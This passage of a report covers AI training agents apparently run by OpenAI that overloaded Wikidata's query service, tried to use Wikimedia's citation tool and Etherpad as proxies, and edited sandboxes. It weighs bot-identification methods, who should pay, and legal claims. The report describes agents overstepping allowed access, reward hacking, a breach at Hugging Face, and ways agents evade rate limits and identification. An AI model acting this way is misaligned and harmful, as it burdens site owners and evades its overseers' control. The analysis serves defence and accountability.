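It has also repeatedly blocked Wikimedia's own programs by mistake. Besides rejecting the updates in May, it banned two of Wikimedia's monitoring programs in April 2024, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. One of them checks whether each server is working, so when a server banned it, the system treated that server as faulty and stopped sending it users' queries. Other servers took over, so few users noticed.

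Each server kept its list of banned clients in its own memory, so engineers cleared the bans by restarting the software. This suggests that a client banned on one server may be able to continue on another, and that a client whose queries go to six servers may get up to six times the allowance for one server.

The plan to move throttling to a gateway would fix this by keeping one count for all of the servers. But the gateway would also need to count processing time. If it only limited each client to 500 requests an hour, a client could send 500 queries of 60 seconds each. That is 30,000 seconds of work, enough to keep about eight queries running at all times, compared with roughly one under the current throttle.

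### Why agents are harder to limit than declared scrapers

A scraper that identifies itself uses the same label and often the same IP addresses every day. If it sends too many requests, Wikimedia can slow down that one client or write to its operator, but OpenAI's agents were much harder to distinguish from other traffic.

If many of the agents used Microsoft's Azure cloud, as they did on DseWiki, Wikimedia could have blocked all requests from Azure. But GitHub normally runs its users' programs on Azure too, so this would probably have blocked the program that made two requests an hour, along with many other small research tools.

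Agents can also browse much as people do, opening a page in a real browser, processing it for several seconds and then following a link. Under Wikimedia's robot policy, programs that make more than five requests a second should not imitate a browser, but an agent reading one page at a time stays far below that rate.

Rate limits are less effective against agents because their sessions are often short. A training run might send 2 million web requests, 20 for each attempt at a question. If each attempt has its own network address, no address sends more than 20 requests, 4% of the hourly allowance for an unidentified program. If the same requests go through ten shared addresses over one day, each address sends about 8,300 an hour, almost 17 times the allowance.

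The difference depends on how the AI company has set up its network. A central service like OpenAI's WebCache could route thousands of agents' requests through a few IP addresses, which would make the agents easy to notice and limit. The company could also limit the requests there, before they reached Wikimedia.

### What Wikimedia asks of AI companies

Deckelmann wants website owners to be able to identify AI systems and choose how those systems interact with their sites, but neither Muncaster nor Bot Mutiny quotes her naming a technical standard she wants companies to adopt.

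Besides allowing or blocking an agent, Wikimedia might let it read articles but not edit them, limit it to 100 queries an hour, or direct it to a bulk copy. Wikimedia can do this only if it can tell which requests come from the agent.

Jamie Beckland of APIContext, a company that monitors APIs, told Muncaster that every organisation with public services must now be able to recognise agents and block them when necessary. That is reasonable advice for an organisation with a security team, but the volunteer who looks after DseWiki cannot be expected to compare the fingerprints of encrypted connections. A good standard should also work for somebody with one server and little time.

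#### robots.txt

The simplest existing method is robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists the pages that programs should not visit. The owner can write different instructions for different programs. Readers don't have to do anything, and small-scale researchers only have to follow the instructions.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from its list of verified bots because it judged that Perplexity was going against websites' preferences. An agent may also never open the file, since browsers and simple Python programs do not check it. The AI company could solve that by having its central web service check the file and refuse forbidden requests. Even then, the file could not easily express a limit such as 100 queries an hour, and it would not restrain an agent that reached the website without going through that service.

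#### Published address lists

If an AI company publishes a list of the network addresses its agents use, websites can recognise those agents regardless of their labels. Wikimedia already accepts such lists from bot operators and downloads them daily. Each list must be on the same domain as the web address in the bot's label, which makes it difficult to submit a list in another company's name. Wikimedia also wants the address ranges to be as small as possible and will not accept, for example, a range covering all of Amazon's cloud.

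OpenAI already publishes lists of the IP addresses its web-fetching services use, and it could do the same for its training agents. It would have to send the agents' requests through addresses that no other company uses. Separate lists for training and for ChatGPT would let Wikimedia limit the training agents without affecting people who ask ChatGPT about an article.

Readers and small researchers would not have to change anything. The method fails when an agent uses Tor or someone else's proxy, because the address would not be on the list.

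#### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposal for identifying bots with cryptographic signatures. A bot's operator creates a pair of keys, publishes the public key on its own website and signs each request with the private key, which it keeps secret. The site receiving the request fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches. The signature expires after a set time and covers the name of the receiving site, so a scraper could not copy it and use it on another site.

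Unlike an address list, a signature works from any computer, including one in a shared cloud. It is also harder to fake than a label, because a valid signature requires the private key. AI companies would have to sign their requests, and websites would need software or a provider to check the signatures.

An agent can send unsigned requests if the company keeps the signing key on the agent's own computer. If the company instead keeps the key in a central web service that signs every request passing through it, the agent has to bypass that service to send an unsigned request.

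A website can learn very little from a missing signature while most programs do not sign their requests. To make signing worthwhile, websites would have to treat signed requests better or unsigned requests worse. Treating unsigned requests worse could harm people who browse anonymously and students who have a small script but no website on which to publish a key. Large AI companies, which could easily sign everything, might end up with better access than either group.

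#### Accounts and keys for heavy users

Wikimedia can introduce accounts and access keys without help from AI companies, and it has largely done so. Its 2026 limits allow a logged-in program 20 times as many requests as an unidentified one. The lower limit applies to any agent that stays anonymous, whatever its operator intended, although the agent can spread its requests over many addresses. It could also create accounts, which might get around the limit until Wikimedia noticed.

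The change also has a technical drawback, because a cache can less easily answer requests that are tied to an account. For this reason, the robot policy used to advise programs against logging in for some requests. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) reproduces an announcement that reverses this advice. Wikimedia expected no significant effect at first and planned to improve caching for logged-in programs over the following year.

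Readers should rarely notice the limit of 1,000 API requests an hour for a browser, but people who share an internet address could. If Wikimedia counted their requests together, 50 students at one school would have 20 requests each an hour, including those made by features such as search suggestions.

Small projects are more exposed to these limits. In another discussion on Wikitech-l (2026), a volunteer worried that people might abandon a modest analysis if getting permission first took a month of discussion. The reply was that the limits for logged-in programs were generous, that tools on Wikimedia's cloud were exempt, and that other operators could ask for an exemption. These are substantial concessions, but newcomers have to know about them to benefit. OpenRefine's developers concluded in *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits* that a better label would probably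 not end their users' errors, and that they should eventually move to a service on Wikimedia's cloud.

#### The requests that identification would miss

With published addresses or signatures, Wikimedia could probably have recognized most of the traffic it attributes to OpenAI as one large client and given it one limit, if the agents were reading Wikidata through routes that OpenAI had approved. This would have been easier for everyone than inferring the operator from logs months later.

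Neither method would have stopped agents from trying to use the citation tool or Etherpad as a proxy. A signature could identify the company whose agent made the attempt, but only if the request went through that company's signing service. To prevent the misuse, Wikimedia has to secure its tools, for instance by restricting who can change their settings.

### Changes since October 2026

Wikimedia does not appear to have announced any new limits, identification rules or changes to its tools since it published its findings on 5 October. News outlets covering its statement reported its demands on AI companies but no new countermeasures. Wikimedia's engineers may have made changes without announcing them, since they can add a traffic rule in minutes and have good reason not to tell scrapers how it works.

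OpenAI's decision to keep its models off the live internet during training and evaluation is the largest relevant change either organisation has reported. Wikimedia cannot easily check whether it is working, because it would first need a reliable way to recognise OpenAI's agents.

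## Who should pay for the damage agents do

Nobody has published an estimate of what OpenAI's agents cost Wikimedia. The Foundation paid for the servers and the investigation, volunteers gave their time, and some users went without the query service for much of four days. Wikimedia wants AI companies to take on more of this burden, and California's Attorney General has made a similar argument in court.

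### What the activity cost

Novaknown quotes Selena Deckelmann telling The Register that pressure on Wikimedia's infrastructure "adds costs for servers and humans". The computing itself was probably cheap. If the agents sent 300,000 queries and each ran for the full 60 seconds, they would have used 5,000 hours of processor time, which would cost US$250 at an assumed 5 cents an hour. Five million pages of one megabyte each would total 5,000 gigabytes and add another US$250 at an assumed 5 cents a gigabyte. These prices are rough, and many files on Wikimedia Commons are larger than a megabyte, but even ten times the total would be only US$5,000.

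This calculation leaves out congestion. A query costs Wikimedia almost nothing when the servers have spare capacity, but during the May outage the same query could have kept somebody else's from finishing. Wikimedia has to buy enough capacity for its busiest hours, so its costs depend more on when requests arrive than on their total number.

Staff time probably cost more. If five people spent three weeks tracing the agents, at US$100 an hour, the investigation would have cost US$60,000, but the Foundation has not published the actual hours. The only actual sum published is the US$500,000 or more a day that OpenAI spends searching its records. OpenAI spends US$60,000 on that search in less than three hours. Paying the same amount to each of 100 affected organisations would cost about as much as 12 days of the search.

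Deckelmann also said that Wikimedia's volunteers "clean up the mess left behind by AI agents". The sandbox edits probably left them little to clean up. Volunteers did more of the unpaid work outside Wikimedia, on the German wiki and in tracing the agents. According to Axios, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data from that wiki to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He belongs to Swarmchasers, an online group whose finds include a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

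The effect on users is the best measured part of the damage, because Wikimedia recorded how long the outage lasted, what share of requests timed out and how out of date the data became. It has not published how many people were affected or how many legitimate users its emergency rate limits cut off. Nobody knows how much of this OpenAI's agents caused.

### Wikimedia's argument

Deckelmann wrote that AI companies were not doing enough to secure their systems and that the burden was "falling onto everyone else, including smaller organizations". According to Greig, the Foundation is concerned that many websites lack the staff or money to investigate such activity or recover from it.

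The best reason to make OpenAI pay is that it can prevent the damage more cheaply than anyone else. Lawyers call such a party the "cheapest cost avoider", an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made well known in his work on accidents. OpenAI could set one limit in the central service through which its agents reach the web. Otherwise, every website has to build its own defences against programs whose operator it can't identify. If 1,000 websites each spent 20 hours on this, that would be 20,000 hours on a problem that a few engineers at OpenAI might solve in weeks.

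Having to pay would also change OpenAI's incentives. A company that pays nothing for its agents' requests has little financial reason to reduce them, just as an agent rewarded only for its answer has little incentive to search less.

OpenAI can pay for the damage its agents do even if it can't prevent all of it. Bot Mutiny quotes the Foundation itself as writing that agents pose "challenges that no one has solutions for", but OpenAI can choose to run fewer agents until it controls them better. It would be unfair to charge OpenAI for everything, though, because Wikimedia had to deal with other scrapers and an ageing database in any case.

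The California Attorney General's Office makes almost the same argument about cost in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which it filed against OpenAI in November 2026. It argues that governments, businesses, civil society organisations and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

### Altman's argument for accepting some harm

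Sam Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" when asked how OpenAI and its rival Anthropic differ on AI safety, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening because of AI* (2026). He was not replying to Wikimedia. Greig dates the interview to 5 October, but Malmén (2026), in *Altman: Vi får acceptera att dåliga saker händer*, reported it on the Swedish news site Omni late on the evening of 4 October.

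Sam Altman's argument was mainly about public access to AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that Altman would not give up the technology's gains in return for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. Altman expects people to do far more good than bad with it. He rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that a single lab should hold it and share out the benefits. But he considers the gravest dangers unacceptable, and gave humans seriously losing control to AI as an example.

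This is a reasonable position on many technologies. Cars kill people, but few countries would ban them for it. A rule that no AI system may ever cause harm would also stop much useful work, including research that could make agents safer.

Accepting some harm still leaves the question of who pays for it. Countries that allow cars usually require drivers to carry insurance, so that the people they injure do not bear the whole cost. If AI's benefits are as large as Altman expects, the companies that profit from it should be able to compensate the people it harms and remain profitable.

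His argument also fits Wikimedia's case poorly because he was defending people's freedom to use AI. If OpenAI's agents were in training, no member of the public had asked them to do anything. OpenAI had chosen to run them, and Wikimedia had no say in the risk.

### The argument that an open site must protect itself

Wikimedia invites programs to use its data through public interfaces, charges most users nothing and lets strangers edit its pages. Someone who offers a free service to every program on the internet can expect heavy use, some of it from operators who ignore the rules. A payment from OpenAI would not stop other scrapers, so Wikimedia needs working limits whatever OpenAI does. Wikimedia's own throttle also made the May outage worse by rejecting updates.

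Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* reports that Bryan Jacobs, whose agent Tom was blocked by Wikipedia's volunteers earlier in the year, predicted that encounters of this kind were "about to become the new normal". In October, Deckelmann used the same phrase for something she said the public should not allow. Jacobs may be right that agents will be common, but that doesn't mean websites should pay for them.

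Deckelmann called the open web "a public good". Economists use that term for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. Wikidata's facts meet the first condition, since any number of people can copy them. The query service is open to everyone, but its servers can run only so many queries at once, so heavy use by some leaves less for others.

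Stricter protection also burdens ordinary users. In January, Wikimedia's emergency block stopped a program that made just two requests an hour. A website that required an account for every query would be easier to defend but less useful to a student trying it for the first time.

The open-site argument therefore supports asking Wikimedia to pay for ordinary resilience, such as a throttle that recognises Wikimedia's own updater. It does not cover the attempts on Etherpad, which Wikimedia's invitation did not allow on any reasonable reading. OpenAI should pay for investigating those attempts if the agents were its own. The cost of the outage is harder to divide without knowing how many of the queries came from OpenAI's agents.

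### What the law offers a site owner

OpenAI and the Wikimedia Foundation are both based in California, so a dispute between them would probably fall under Californian and US federal law. A site owner could bring several kinds of claim, and some fit the agents' activities much better than others.

#### Computer-misuse statutes

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or beyond what the owner has authorised. A site owner can sue after losing at least US$5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an offence counts towards that sum, so 50 hours of staff time at US$100 an hour would be enough.

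Courts have read "authorization" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fairly narrowly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that collecting pages anyone can open without a password probably does not violate the Act.

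The sandbox edits are a weak basis for a federal claim, because the software lets anyone save text in a public sandbox. The agents ignored the volunteers' rule about approval, but they didn't bypass any barrier. California's Penal Code section 502 could cover more, since it prohibits knowingly accessing a computer and adding or altering data without permission. The changes to the citation tool fit that wording better than the sandbox edits do.

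The attempts to compromise Etherpad fit these laws best. The federal Act covers attempts as well as successful break-ins. Under section 502, an owner can also recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered or damaged a system, and part of Wikimedia's investigation was this kind of check. OpenAI could reply that the attempts failed and gave its agents no more access than the public has.

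Heavy querying is hard to call unauthorised when Wikimedia offers the service to everyone. The claim would be stronger if agents had changed their network addresses to get around a block. Section 502 also prohibits knowingly disrupting a computer service without permission, and the federal Act prohibits intentionally impairing a computer's availability by sending it commands. Wikimedia would need evidence of what OpenAI knew or intended in May, and none is public.

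Knowledge is hard to prove for all of these claims, because the agents chose the individual steps. Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The person suing still has to prove the rest of the claim, including knowledge where the statute requires it.

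According to The Next Web, OpenAI has disputed that its agents' activity on the German wiki amounted to hacking. The objection is fair for posts on a site that anyone can edit, but it would be much less convincing for the attempts on Etherpad.

The older claim of trespass to chattels may suit the heavy querying better. It covers interference with another person's movable property, including computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court ruled that unwanted emails were not a trespass unless they damaged the computers or impaired their functioning. An outage is an impairment, but Wikimedia would have to show that OpenAI's agents helped cause it.

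#### Breach of the terms of use

Wikimedia's terms of use prohibit disruptive automated use that the community has not approved. They also prohibit placing an undue burden on its servers and, except under certain conditions, testing its systems for vulnerabilities. As written, these rules cover most of what the agents did.

Wikimedia would have difficulty showing that OpenAI agreed to the terms. American courts usually look for evidence that a user had fair notice of the terms and did something to accept them. When someone edits a Wikipedia page in a browser, a notice next to the publish button states that publishing means agreeing to the terms, but no such notice appears when a program sends a query to Wikidata.

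The sandbox edits are therefore the easiest basis for a contract claim, at least if the agents used the ordinary editing page. OpenAI might be bound even though no person there read the notice, because California's law on electronic transactions allows software to form a contract on its owner's behalf. But the damages would be tiny, since a line of text in a sandbox costs Wikimedia almost nothing.

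The harm from the queries could be substantial, but it is doubtful that OpenAI agreed to Wikimedia's terms. Wikimedia might argue that a company as familiar with its websites as OpenAI must know the terms. For Etherpad, Wikimedia would also have to show that the terms apply to a separate tool that people can open without an account.

#### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, Wikimedia would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused damage. It would not have to prove that OpenAI intended any harm.

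The easiest part of the case to argue may be that OpenAI took too little care. It had studied reward hacking for about a decade, so it knew that models in training look for ways to earn reward that their designers did not intend. How much it should have foreseen by May is less certain, because the Hugging Face breach and most of the cases OpenAI has published came later.

The type of damage is a bigger obstacle, because California's courts generally don't allow negligence claims for financial loss without an injury or property damage. That rule could bar claims for staff time spent on an investigation, or for the afternoon lost by a librarian whose queries timed out and who has no contract with OpenAI either.

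The sandbox edits did too little harm to be worth a negligence claim. The attempts on Etherpad led to investigation costs, which might count as purely financial losses. The queries could have caused the most harm, but a claim over them would depend on proving causation. California's courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and it normally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it.

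Wikimedia would therefore probably lose if other scrapers alone had been enough to overload the servers. Even if Wikimedia won, OpenAI could ask for lower damages by arguing that whoever runs an open site must protect it, and that Wikimedia's throttle was faulty.

### Lawsuits, investigations and proposed rules

Wikimedia does not appear to have sued OpenAI over the agents or publicly threatened to. Deckelmann asked the company to accept responsibility, but there is no sign that she asked for money. The Foundation has filed a court brief on ChatGPT's use of live pages, so it is willing to argue about AI in court. Here, it may prefer OpenAI's help with the analysis to a lawsuit that could cost more than it recovered. OpenAI offered Australia credits from its Daybreak fund after the Medicare breach but has announced no such offer to Wikimedia.

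#### The non-profit's lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on 29 September 2026. LASST argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit relies on section 502 and the new law about autonomous AI. It also alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

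*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order to prevent another such attack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST may first have to show that it is entitled to sue, because section 502 gives that right to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data, and the breached systems were Hugging Face's. Wikimedia would not have that problem if it sued over its own servers. A ruling on what OpenAI "knowingly" did through its agents would help other site owners judge whether to bring claims.

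#### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed California's suit in San Francisco on 16 November. The suit is mainly about the attack on Hugging Face but also lists Wikimedia among the earlier cases (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight.

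The state accuses OpenAI of violating California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its testing, and of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. Florida has also sued OpenAI for public nuisance, along with negligence, in a separate case about ChatGPT's effects on its users, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

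California is asking for penalties of US$2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be US$200,000, less than OpenAI spends on its record search in half a day. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every person OpenAI misled. Civil penalties go to public funds, so Wikimedia would receive none of it.

The nuisance claim could do more for affected websites. A court can order a defendant to fix a nuisance, and in an earlier case, California courts made manufacturers pay into a fund for dealing with lead paint. The state has not publicly proposed a fund for websites, and identifying everyone the agents affected would be harder than finding old paint.

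OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major lab faces. Other labs' failures could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but not that they were adequate. Those failures also strengthen the case for rules that apply to every lab.

#### Federal action in the United States

Greig reports that at a Senate hearing in the week before Wikimedia's statement, members of both parties raised the idea of making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause. Congress has not passed such a law. A liability law could help Wikimedia most by covering investigation costs and by making the AI company prove what its agents did, since the company holds the records.

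The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was looking into possible violations of consumer protection law. A subpoena demands evidence and does not mean the agency has found wrongdoing. The investigation could reveal more about the agents, but Wikimedia's losses are not an obvious fit for a consumer case because it incurred them as a website owner rather than a customer.

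OpenAI signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety with other companies at the White House on 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. If the standards cover it, an auditor could check whether OpenAI limits the load its agents place on other people's websites. The commitments Reuters describes do not include compensation.

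#### Australia's plans

Australia's government has been planning tighter control of AI since the Medicare breach (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). Australian rules on notice or liability would not directly govern a dispute between two Californian organisations. They could still help Wikimedia if OpenAI adopted the same procedures worldwide, for example by promptly notifying every affected site of the times and text of its agents' requests.
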